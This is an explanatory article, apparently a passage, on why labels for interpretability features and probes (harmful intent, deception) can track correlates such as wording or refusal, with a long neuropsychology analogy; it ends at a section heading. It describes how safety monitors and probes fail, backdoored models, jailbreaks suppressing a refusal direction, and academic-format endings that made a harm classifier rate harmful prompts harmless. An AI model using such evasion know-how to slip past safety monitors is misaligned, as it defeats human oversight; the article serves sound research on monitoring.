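# Telling a safety concept from its correlates when labelling model features

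## What does a label on a model feature claim?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Much of this work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of finding a part of the model's internal activity that rises and falls with a recognisable idea, and naming it. The part is called a *feature* and its name is a *label*. Researchers have labelled features "deception", "sycophantic praise" and "harmful request", and companies now run safety monitors that read the same kind of activity. A label can be wrong in a way that is easy to miss, because the feature may follow a *correlate*, something that usually accompanies the idea, instead of the idea itself.

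Suppose a unit inside a model becomes active whenever a user asks for bomb-making instructions, and a researcher labels it "harmful intent". The unit might instead be responding to violent words, to the phrasing "how to make", to weapons as a subject, or to the refusal that the model is about to write. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a real case in preliminary notes. Two units in one of the company's models seemed specific to bomb-making in the sample texts displayed for them, so the researchers tried their own prompts. The first unit reached 89% of its highest displayed activity on "How to make a bomb", but 115% on a username containing "bombayrocks" and 112% on a request for a meme about the bomb emoji. The username counts against the label "explosives", and the emoji, which contains no letters, counts against "the letters b-o-m-b". The second unit, which the team had labelled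 as a harmful-request feature, reached 79% on "How do I make a bomb?" and 78% on "What's in The Anarchist Cookbook?", which someone could ask without intending harm.

### Activity, directions and two ways to get a feature

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The numbers at any stage are the model's internal activity. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is another list of *d* numbers. To find how far the activity extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives their dot product. For activity (2, −1, 3) and direction (1, 0, 1), the dot product is 5.

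Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Directions seem less prone to this, and most work on labelled features rests on the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this idea as a useful approximation with known exceptions. It reserves the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In looser, common usage, people call a direction or unit a feature as soon as they treat it as carrying a concept, which leaves open whether it does.

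A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) yields features with no concept chosen in advance. It is a network trained to rewrite the model's activity *x* as a few active units out of a great many, and then to rebuild *x* from those few:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder, on the left, computes the activity of each unit *i*, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each unit's activity by its direction $d_i$ and sums the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the units' total activity, which pushes most activities to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 units were active on a given token.

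Nothing in that training objective refers to concepts. After training, a person, or quite often another language model, looks at the texts that activate a unit and writes a label for it. One text can fit several labels. Templeton and colleagues found that the five most active units on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for that landmark, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks in general. Somebody who saw only that phrase could have given any of the five labels to any of the five units.

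A *probe* starts from the label. The researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's activity. In a linear probe the score is a dot product plus a constant, and the direction *w* is the feature. *Difference in means* gets a direction *u* with no classifier at all, by subtracting the average activity on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it:

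$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad u = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

### Faults in the data, in the name and in the model

A probe can learn any difference between its two sets of training examples, whether or not its label names that difference. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on probes for harmful intent. They had taken harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another, and the two sets differed in formatting, for instance in whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the team made the formatting uniform. Sometimes the training examples represent a different concept from the one the label names. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception, which differ most in their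 training data. Developers had presented some of them as deception probes, although the data in effect trained them to detect lies. Deception is a different concept from lying, because people can deceive with true statements.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurately a probe can detect a concept in an image-recognition network when it was trained without examples of that concept. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary probe, gathered horse-free images that it mistook for horses, and trained a second probe with those images in place of the horse images. Then they tested both on actual horses. Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained without the concept averaged 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Correlates alone were therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the ordinary probes' margin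 over guessing. This does not prove that the ordinary probes relied on correlates, but the two probes' directions for each concept were also fairly similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical). The researchers add that their field scrutinises directions found without supervision but rarely questions those from probes. This is understandable, since someone who chose the label in advance is inclined to believe that the probe learned it.

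When an SAE unit has the wrong label, the mistake is more likely in the naming than in the unit. Anthropic's two bomb units may detect something well, but the display drew on too narrow a set of texts. A misnamed unit can be corrected by renaming it, without the new data that a wrongly trained probe would need.

Neither error shows that the model lacks the concept. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, then tested them out-of-distribution, on collections not used in training. One probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B detected 42% of the malicious prompts in one collection and 29% in another. When the researchers asked the same model to classify the prompts, it was right on 99.8% and 99.5% of them. Across three models, accuracy under direct questioning ranged from 96.5% to 99.8%. The model could evidently tell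 harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probe had failed to pick up the distinction.

However, a right answer to a direct question does not prove that the activity being probed already held the distinction, because the question may prompt the model to work out something that it does not work out when it merely reads the request. Low probe accuracy does not prove that the distinction was absent either, and Barez and colleagues count that inference ("low probe accuracy, therefore not encoded") among the misuses of probing.

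SAEs leave a similar ambiguity. Smith and colleagues found that no single SAE unit could detect harmful intent, while a linear probe could do so almost perfectly. The probe's training data included disguised harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked harmful. The model may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE missed, or it may have no single such concept and the probe may have combined many others into a useful mixture. The team left both explanations open.

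### The label as a prediction

*Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Read that way, a label is a prediction about cases nobody has looked at yet. The prediction has to cover the cases in which the *target concept*, the one the label names, and its correlate disagree, because everywhere else the rival labels predict the same thing. Take "harmful intent" against "violent wording":

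| Prompt | Score if the feature follows intent | Score if it follows wording |
|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb? | high | high |
| How do I get into my neighbour's bank account? | high | low |
| How do I kill a Python process? | low | high |
| How do I bake bread? | low | low |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the labels. A test set that contains every combination has a *crossed design*. Many ordinary test sets consist mostly of prompts like those in the first and last rows.

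*AUROC*, the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For a detector that follows only wording, the score depends on which rows are in the test set. It gets a perfect 1.0 on the first and last rows, and 0.5, no better than guessing, on all four rows in equal numbers. On the middle rows alone it gets 0, because it ranks every harmless prompt above every harmful one.

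Even on the right task, a high AUROC may be weak evidence of what a direction represents. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, studied models with a planted backdoor, which behave normally until a trigger appears. They used short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and took the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Their explanation was that the activations for the two sets of prompts lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction is an excellent detector of this backdoor, but its high AUROC is poor evidence that it represents the concept of danger.

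### Four kinds of correlate

*Surface properties* are correlates visible in the text itself, such as vocabulary, phrasing and format. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as the Python question above. These correlates are the easiest to test for, since one can often change the wording without changing the meaning.

Rewording a text does not remove its topic, so a unit that responds to the topic of bombs will be active on both a news report about a bombing and a request for a bomb recipe. Templeton and colleagues found a unit that contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine. They call it a general harm-related feature, and it is active on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Because a text can describe theft without asking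 for help with it, this broad label is more prudent than "harmful request".

Mentions of a concept are closer to the target than other correlates, and harder to separate from instances of it. An actor rehearsing a liar's line is not lying, and neither is someone translating it. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in research that ascribes human-like misbehaviour to models, reports that deception probes often raised false alarms on honest material of this sort, as well as on sarcasm and role-play. Opinions differ on whether such breadth is a defect. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for security vulnerabilities was active both on flawed code and on discussions of such flaws. They took this as some cause for optimism, because an SAE trained on abstract discussion of a danger might also catch concrete cases, but they also warned that knowing about lies is different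 from telling them. Their optimism is reasonable if the aim is to find candidates. In an alarm, the same breadth means false positives whenever somebody discusses the subject.

Finally, a feature may track the *behaviour that the concept triggers*. Chatbots mostly refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together in ordinary data. One post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, describes a "refuse and redirect" feature that is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Such examples cannot show whether the feature tracks the harm or the model's response to it. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, can provide examples of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Smith and colleagues therefore kept the label "harmful" on a prompt even when a jailbreak had stopped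 the model from refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, which diverge most in the late layers. It also hypothesises that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the harm signal is present.

### Patients, monitors and audits

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem in people. Some patients with brain damage failed on animals and plants but coped with tools and furniture, and others had more trouble with verbs than with nouns. "Living things" and "verbs" were the obvious labels for these deficits, but both categories have correlates that could also explain the failures. People know animals largely by how they look, such as a zebra's stripes, and tools largely by what they are for. Living things can also be less familiar and harder to recognise in a drawing, and verbs tend to call up a mental image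 less easily than nouns do. A patient who failed on living things might have lost knowledge of that category, knowledge of how things look, or only the ability to recognise harder items, and the test score was consistent with all three. Neuropsychologists argued over such cases for decades. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over them because they can run the same model on ten thousand new prompts within hours.

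*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a team at Google with adding probes to production deployments of its Gemini models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores every token a model reads or writes. They set its alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of benign validation sessions. At that setting it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text. A monitor like this can be useful without a correct label, as long as the traffic resembles the data its builders tested it on. The 5% limit applies only to those benign sessions. If the score tracked hacking vocabulary, a security team discussing a break-in could set off the alarm far more often, and an attacker who avoided that vocabulary might never set it off. Alfano and colleagues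 partly guard against this by labelling each passage separately, so that a refusal or some defensive work inside a harmful conversation counts as benign.

Audits depend on the label more than monitors do. An auditor who reports that a "deception" feature stayed inactive throughout a model's test runs is treating that as evidence of honesty. If the feature actually responds to the vocabulary of stories about liars, the auditor has learned only that the model wrote no such stories.

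## Why do the usual labelling methods mistake a correlate for the concept?

An SAE can have millions of units, too many for people to read through, so language models write most of the labels. This began in 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version for SAEs (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024), and most current labelling follows much the same steps.

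In one study, researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each unit became active. For each unit, they marked the active tokens in 40 short passages and asked a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the passages had in common. One description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They scored each description by *detection*, in which a judging model reads the description and predicts which of a set of other passages would activate the unit. In a variant called *fuzzing*, the judge decides which passages have the right tokens marked. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so comparing the two scores gives some warning that a unit may be detecting words rather than a concept.

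Labelling can still mistake a correlate for the concept. The describing model sees only passages on which the unit was active, and it is told to look for what they share and ignore uninformative examples. A harmless passage among many harmful ones is the best evidence against the label "harmful intent", but the model could easily treat it as uninformative. The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on only the strongest examples described those well but failed to cover weaker activity, while labels based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be meaningful.

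Scoring can also miss a wrong label, because the inactive passages are usually random. Random web text is unlikely to contain either a request for a weapon or violent wording, so "harmful intent" and "violent wording" both correctly predict that the unit will be inactive. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead uses inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, and these were better at exposing wrong labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar check, using up to 50 passages on which the unit is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. Such passages count against "harmful intent" only if they happen to include a harmful request in mild words.

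The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rescored the same units while changing the text collection, the random draw of passages, the describing model or the wording of the description. When they changed only the draw, stable differences between units accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 7% on another. The ten best-scoring units in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in the next. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training found a concept.

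### Specificity and sensitivity

*Specificity*, as interpretability researchers use the word, is how reliably the concept is present when the unit is active. *Sensitivity* is how reliably the unit is active when the concept is present. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test clears. The interpretability sense is closer to what statisticians call precision.)

Top examples can test only specificity, and only for strong activity. The researcher selects them because the unit is active on them, so they cannot include a harmful request on which it was inactive. Templeton and colleagues looked beyond the top examples and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activating passages for each of four units, from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activity matched the description well, and those with weak activity matched it less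 well. The team had more difficulty testing sensitivity, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using the label. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a unit, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Most units did well. But of 1,347 units with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the unit indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it, so bad imitations do not explain the failures.

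Average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million units, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*. A unit for mathematics may be inactive on an algebra text because a narrower algebra unit is already active, and the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active unit than for two. A "harmful requests" unit could miss requests about bombs for the same reason.

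A low score on this test shows that a unit is narrower than its examples suggest. But a high score does not show that the label is right, because a model that imitates passages full of violent words will probably write more violent words.

### A thousand prompts

An invented example shows how well a wrong label can do on ordinary data. Take 1,000 prompts and a list of trigger words, such as "bomb" and "poison":

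| | With a trigger word | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 | 500 |

A unit that detects only the words is active on 500 prompts, of which 475 are harmful. As a detector of harmful intent, it is right on 950 of the 1,000 prompts, and its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 95%. If the strength of its activity is unrelated to intent, about 19 of its top 20 examples will be harmful, and roughly one time in three all 20 will be. The describing model labels the unit "harmful intent", which is a reasonable reading of those examples.

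The unit is wrong on all 50 prompts where word and intent disagree. It is active on the 25 harmless prompts that contain a trigger word and inactive on the 25 harmful prompts that do not. Only these 50 prompts distinguish the two hypotheses. A random test of 100 prompts would include about five of them, and 95 right out of 100 looks like a good detector with a little noise. Adding more prompts from the same source would leave the score at 95%. Sorting the errors by wording would reveal the pattern, but an automatic score doesn't show it because it combines all the errors into a single number.

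One could try to label units without activating texts. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a unit's direction into a model's activity and train the model's later layers to describe it. They consider the usual labels superficial because people or models infer them from observed behaviour. Their method also works on units it was not trained on, including units from other SAEs. However, the later layers must learn from descriptions, and if these came from top-activating examples, the trained model would presumably still write "harmful intent" for a unit that only detects a word.

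### Why sparsity favours simple cues

The unit in the example was a word detector by assumption. There is some reason to expect SAEs to produce such units. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, represent a model's activity on a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The other part, *g*, represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over many other directions. In the simplified SAE, a sparsity penalty of λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

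Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, *g* covers 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its squared size. The other 100 components together start as large as the cue, but each is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2. Nearly all become zero, and together they keep about 1% of their squared size. A researcher who looks for units that distinguish reasoning from other text will therefore mostly find the cue.

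The researchers offer this as motivation, not as an account of how real SAEs train, so their experiments are stronger evidence. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 units whose activity differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each unit into non-reasoning text, which activated 45% to 90% of the units. For the remaining units, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No unit met all the criteria for a reasoning feature. The test was strict, since the team tried several ways of inserting words and counted the strongest effect. Still, the usual way of choosing "reasoning" units had evidently selected many word detectors.

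### What a classifier learns when two properties agree

A probe can also learn a correlate instead of the concept, even though it has no sparsity penalty of this kind. If two properties always occur together in its training examples, the data don't determine which one it learns.

Experimenters tested what happens when two properties of text are perfectly correlated in the training data. They used the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 37 properties, ranging from language and capital letters to lying, harmfulness and sycophancy. In one case the training set contained only Spanish code and English prose, so a classifier could separate the two perfectly either by language or by whether the text was code. The experimenters then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give opposite answers. They repeated this for 663 pairs of properties, matching each pair both ways, with linear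 probes and with fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model.

Their measure was how far the classifier's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gave to one answer over the other) favoured property A over property B, averaged over the two held-out combinations. They then gave each property one number, its *feature strength* *s*, where "feature" means a property of the text:

$$\text{margin of A over B} \approx s_A - s_B$$

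The difference between two properties' strengths predicts which one a classifier will follow, much as the difference between two players' chess ratings predicts the result of a game. When the experimenters calculated the strengths without a given pair, the strengths correctly predicted which property the classifier would follow for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning.

For probes, a little algebra explains most of this. Suppose that property A shifts the average activity by **α** when present and by −**α** when absent, and that B does the same with **β**. The training examples have both properties or neither, so the difference in means points along **α** + **β**. For a test example that has A but not B, the score relative to the midpoint is

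$$(\alpha + \beta)\cdot(\alpha - \beta) = \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 - \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

This is positive if A shifts the activity more than B does. The probe tracks whichever property has the larger effect on the activity, even if the researcher meant it to learn the other one.

Safety concepts do badly under this rule. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest properties, while language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest. Wang and colleagues' harm probes wrongly flagged harmless text that contained alarming words, as one would expect if wording shifts the activity more than intent does. Making the lies in a text more blatant barely affected the probes. Naming the intended property in the prompt helped fine-tuned classifiers, but not probes.

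It helped more to break the correlation by adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker property. The classifier then handled the last combination correctly in 69% of cases. The failures were mostly on safety behaviours such as lying. Language models wrote nearly all of these passages. Real training data also rarely has a perfect correlation, so an ordinary probe will usually have at least a few counterexamples to learn from.

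### Academic style as a sign of harmlessness

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests about bioweapons, using the activity of SAE units as input. One unit that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions for academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headings. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. This correlation was useless for the task because anyone can ask for a dangerous protocol in the format of a journal article.

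Test scores would not have revealed the problem. When the team removed the unit and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic test sets, which contained the same correlation, and did not change on the set they called "human". They then added each of three academic-style endings, such as a request for an abstract of at most 150 words, to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier now rated almost all of the 900 results harmless, and so did a classifier trained on the model's raw activity.

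The unit's label was right, since the unit did detect academic formatting. The error was in taking the classifier's output to mean "harmful". Readable units also helped the team find the error. When they looked for weaknesses using the raw activity instead, they came up with endings that mostly thanked the reader for help, and these fooled the classifiers far less often.

### Removing a correlate that consists of words

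Once a correlate shows up as a labelled unit, researchers can try to remove it. In 2024, Marks and colleagues proposed a method for this called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on short biographies of nurses and professors, with training data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A probe trained on this data was 63% accurate on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. They identified the SAE units that most influenced the probe, judged by hand which had nothing to do with profession, ablated those and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose to 93%, matching a probe trained on balanced data.

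Critics answered that the test was too easy. Ten of the 55 ablated units came from the SAE right after the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbours. Without any retraining, ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55 and 84% for the other 45. On the group of biographies that the probe classified least accurately, ablating the ten gave 72.3% and ablating the other 45 gave 58.5%. The task could also be done without SAEs. After the critics deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, a new probe on an early layer reached 93.7%, and one on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used reached 86.5%.

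Features for single words were thus nearly enough. The critics concluded only that this dataset cannot show whether SHIFT would work on safety concepts, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting a list of words cannot separate sycophancy from honest agreement. In 2026, Chanin audited Spurious Correlation Removal, a benchmark score for the same kind of task, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using it to evaluate SAEs.

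### Labels from annotated datasets

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do without a describing model and take their labels from people. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen ran such posts through the model Gemma 2 and counted an SAE unit as positive on a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens. They then scored every pairing of a unit with a tag:

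$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of tagged posts on which the unit is positive, *FP* is the number of untagged posts on which it is positive, and *FN* is the number of tagged posts on which it is not. The formula penalises both poor specificity and poor sensitivity, so it clearly improves on using top examples.

The weight *w* depends on how common the tag is and on a setting that the researchers tune. They chose a setting that penalises false positives heavily. For a tag on 5% of posts, one false positive counts as much as about 53 misses, so the score again depends mostly on specificity. They suspect this works well because users often don't tag topics they mention only in passing, and a strict score favours units that respond to a post's main topic.

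To check the labels, they fixed each unit at a high value while the model wrote, and had another model rate whether the text included the tagged topic. The results were clearly better than with labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE units, and nearly as good as when they asked the model to include the topic. They think this check guards against the quirks of a particular dataset. Passing it is good evidence that a unit has to do with baseball, but a direction for baseball vocabulary would probably pass too.

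With this method, the confusion between a concept and its correlate comes mostly from the dataset. Suppose people tagged the 1,000 prompts for harmful intent without a mistake. With *w* set to 1, the word detector would still score 0.95, and it would get the label "harmful intent" unless the SAE contained a better unit. A larger *w* would lower the score, but Jørgensen and Hansen keep the 50 highest-scoring pairs, however low their scores are. The advantage is that people can repair a dataset. If someone added 450 harmful prompts without trigger words and 450 harmless prompts with them, all four combinations would be equally common. The word detector's score would fall to 0.5, while a unit that followed intent would still score 1.

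## How did neuropsychologists test whether some patients had lost knowledge of living things?

Neuropsychologists also had to correct their datasets, and they took most of a decade to see how much correction was needed. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) described four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. All four had severe amnesia. In the clinic, they also seemed to have far more trouble with animals, plants and food than with everyday objects.

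The researchers examined two patients in detail. JBR was a 23-year-old electronics student who spoke fluently and scored about average on intelligence tests, and SBY was a 48-year-old naval officer. Each tried to name or describe 96 coloured pictures, half showing animals and plants and half showing inanimate objects, and then tried to define the names when he heard them. The names in the two halves were about equally common. Three judges accepted any reasonable evidence that the patient had the core idea, but gave no credit for the general category ("an animal") or for parts visible in the picture, such as a tail.

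| | Pictures of living things | Pictures of objects | Names of living things | Names of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBR | 6% | 90% | 8% | 79% |
| SBY | 0% | 75% | 0% | 52% |

JBR defined a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going" but had no answer for "parrot". SBY thought a wasp was a "bird that flies". Both usually knew what general kind of thing a word referred to, and JBR gave the right broad category for 90% of the living things he heard named.

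The patients failed on spoken names as well as pictures, so a fault in visual recognition could not explain the whole deficit. Trouble with speaking could not explain it either, because the deficit also appeared in tasks that required no speech. The other two patients, KB and ING, spoke too little to define anything, so the researchers said a word and asked them to point to one of five pictures. KB was right for 45% of animals, 55% of foods and 85% of objects, compared with 20% expected from guessing. JBR also mimed how to use real foods and objects, and succeeded with 20% of the foods and 65% of the objects.

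The deficit therefore seemed to lie in what the patients knew. The natural label for it, "living things", never fitted exactly, because JBR also struggled with a food category that included cake, beer, cheese and ice cream. JBR identified only 20% of the food pictures, compared with 87% of the objects shown alongside them.

### Were the living things just harder?

In the usual picture sets, the living things were less familiar than the objects, their names were rarer, and their drawings were more complicated. Mahon and Caramazza (2009), in their review of the field, *Concepts and Categories*, write that these three properties may be unbalanced when a researcher samples items at random from different categories.

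Warrington and Shallice had considered whether familiarity could explain the difference between categories. They showed the patient SBY 100 standard drawings with existing familiarity ratings, and he identified 13% of the animals, 25% of the foods and 60% of the objects. The difference remained after they adjusted for familiarity and word frequency. They also had unpublished ratings in which healthy people found foods more familiar than the other categories at a given word frequency, yet food was one of the patient JBR's worst categories.

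Funnell and Sheridan (1992) varied category and familiarity independently when testing a patient. When they matched living and non-living things for familiarity, word frequency and name agreement (how consistently people give a picture the same name), the patient no longer did worse on living things. Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin (1992) matched their items for word frequency, familiarity and visual complexity, and their patient's deficit also disappeared. Gaffan and Heywood (1993) reported that even healthy people had more trouble with living things. A difficulty that healthy people share must come at least partly from the pictures, so on this reading the deficit should have been labelled "harder items".

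That label does not easily fit patients who show the reverse pattern. Warrington and McCarthy described a woman, VER, who matched a spoken word to the right picture for 86% of animals and 96% of flowers but only 63% of objects. Another of their patients, YOT, matched different pictures of the same animal perfectly but scored 69% with pictures of objects. If living things were harder for everybody, these two patients should not have done better on them. But VER's objects may have been unusually hard, since she and JBR took different tests. Mahon and Caramazza therefore give more weight to opposite deficits on the same materials, such as those Hillis and Caramazza reported in two patients in 1991. Difficulty cannot explain both of those patients' scores, though it may still explain the scores of any one patient, including the one Funnell and Sheridan tested.

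Farah, Meyer and McMullen (1996), in *The Living Nonliving Dissociation Is Not an Artifact*, argued that the matched tests had been too small to detect a deficit. They gave Funnell and Sheridan's items to two other patients with the same kind of brain injury and similar behaviour, using the same design and analysis. Category made no significant difference when each patient saw each item once, but both patients did significantly worse on the living things when the researchers repeated the items several times.

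An invented case shows why the first result is unsurprising. Suppose a patient can really name 75% of objects but only 50% of equally familiar living things, and sees 20 pictures of each. The expected difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 points. A conventional significance test needs a difference of about 29 points, so it would miss this deficit more often than not. Five showings of each picture would reduce the standard error to about 7 points if every answer were independent.

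A patient's repeated answers to the same picture are not independent. When JBR took one picture test twice in a day, he mostly got the same items right and wrong both times. Repeating a test therefore gives good evidence that a patient does worse on the particular living things it shows, but weaker evidence about living things in general, which have to be tested with new pictures.

Better evidence comes from studies that measured many correlates at once. Laiacona, Barbarotto and Capitani (1993), in *Perceptual and associative knowledge in category-specific impairment of semantic memory*, studied two people with head injuries, GR and FM. They adjusted for word frequency, familiarity, name agreement, visual complexity, how typical each item was of its category and how well each picture matched people's mental image of the thing. The patients still did significantly worse with living things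 in every task. They also answered questions about the items. Healthy people had found the questions about living things harder, but the patients' deficit remained after an adjustment for that difference.

The assumption that living things are naturally harder began to look doubtful, because healthy people sometimes do better with them on matched sets. Låg, Hveem and colleagues (2006), in *The visual basis of category effects in object identification*, tried to explain why people recognise living things faster and more accurately than nonliving ones. They suspected that the overall outline of a living thing reveals more about what it is. If healthy people have this advantage, a patient who scores equally on both matched sets may have lost it, and so may have lost more knowledge of living things than of nonliving ones. The same reasoning applies to a probe that scores equally well on two groups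 of prompts when one group should have been easier.

### Knowledge of how things look

Matching for familiarity separates "living things" from "harder items", but not from any other property that most living things share, just as a test that crosses harmful intent with violent wording leaves intent tied to topic. Warrington and Shallice had already proposed one such shared property. People tell a strawberry from a raspberry by fine differences in colour, shape, size and texture, but they tell chalk from a crayon or a pencil by what one writes on with it. Warrington and Shallice suggested that the patients might have lost *sensory* attributes, above all visual ones, and kept *functional* attributes, which concern what a thing does or is for. This became known as the sensory/functional account.

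The two labels disagree about objects that people recognise mainly by their appearance. JBR had tried to define 12 fairly common words from each of 26 categories, and so had a healthy man of similar age and occupation. Some of their scores out of 12 were:

| Category | JBR | Healthy man |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen utensils | 10 | 12 |
| Body parts | 10 | 11 |
| Animals | 6 | 11 |
| Cloth | 2 | 8 |
| Musical instruments | 2 | 12 |
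| Precious stones | 1 | 8 |
| Vegetables | 0 | 11 |

JBR failed on cloth, precious stones and musical instruments, which are not alive, but did well on body parts, which belong to living things. His score on animals fell in between. Warrington and Shallice had estimated from his scores on other words that he should get 9.5 of the animals right, and he got 6, which was not significantly lower. His deficit was therefore fairly mild for common animals, even though animals are its central example.

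The sensory/functional account explains cloth and precious stones well. Their uses are so general that people can hardly tell silk from cotton, or a ruby from an emerald, without knowing how they look or feel. Musical instruments and body parts fit less well, and in 1984 the researchers called them the major anomalies. By 1987 Warrington and McCarthy counted them as support, arguing that instruments differ mainly in their sensory attributes and body parts mainly in what people do with them. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the scores, so it is weaker support than a correct prediction would have been. The account also does not easily explain why JBR was good at weather, since it is hard to say what function separates rain from snow.

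A more serious difficulty was that the patients also had trouble with non-visual facts about living things. A person who has lost only visual attributes should still know that people keep parrots as pets and that parrots can talk. JBR could say nothing about parrots. A patient of Silveri and Gainotti was worse at identifying animals from descriptions of their appearance than from other descriptions, such as "king of the jungle", but he identified only 58% from those other descriptions.

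### A network with no category for living things

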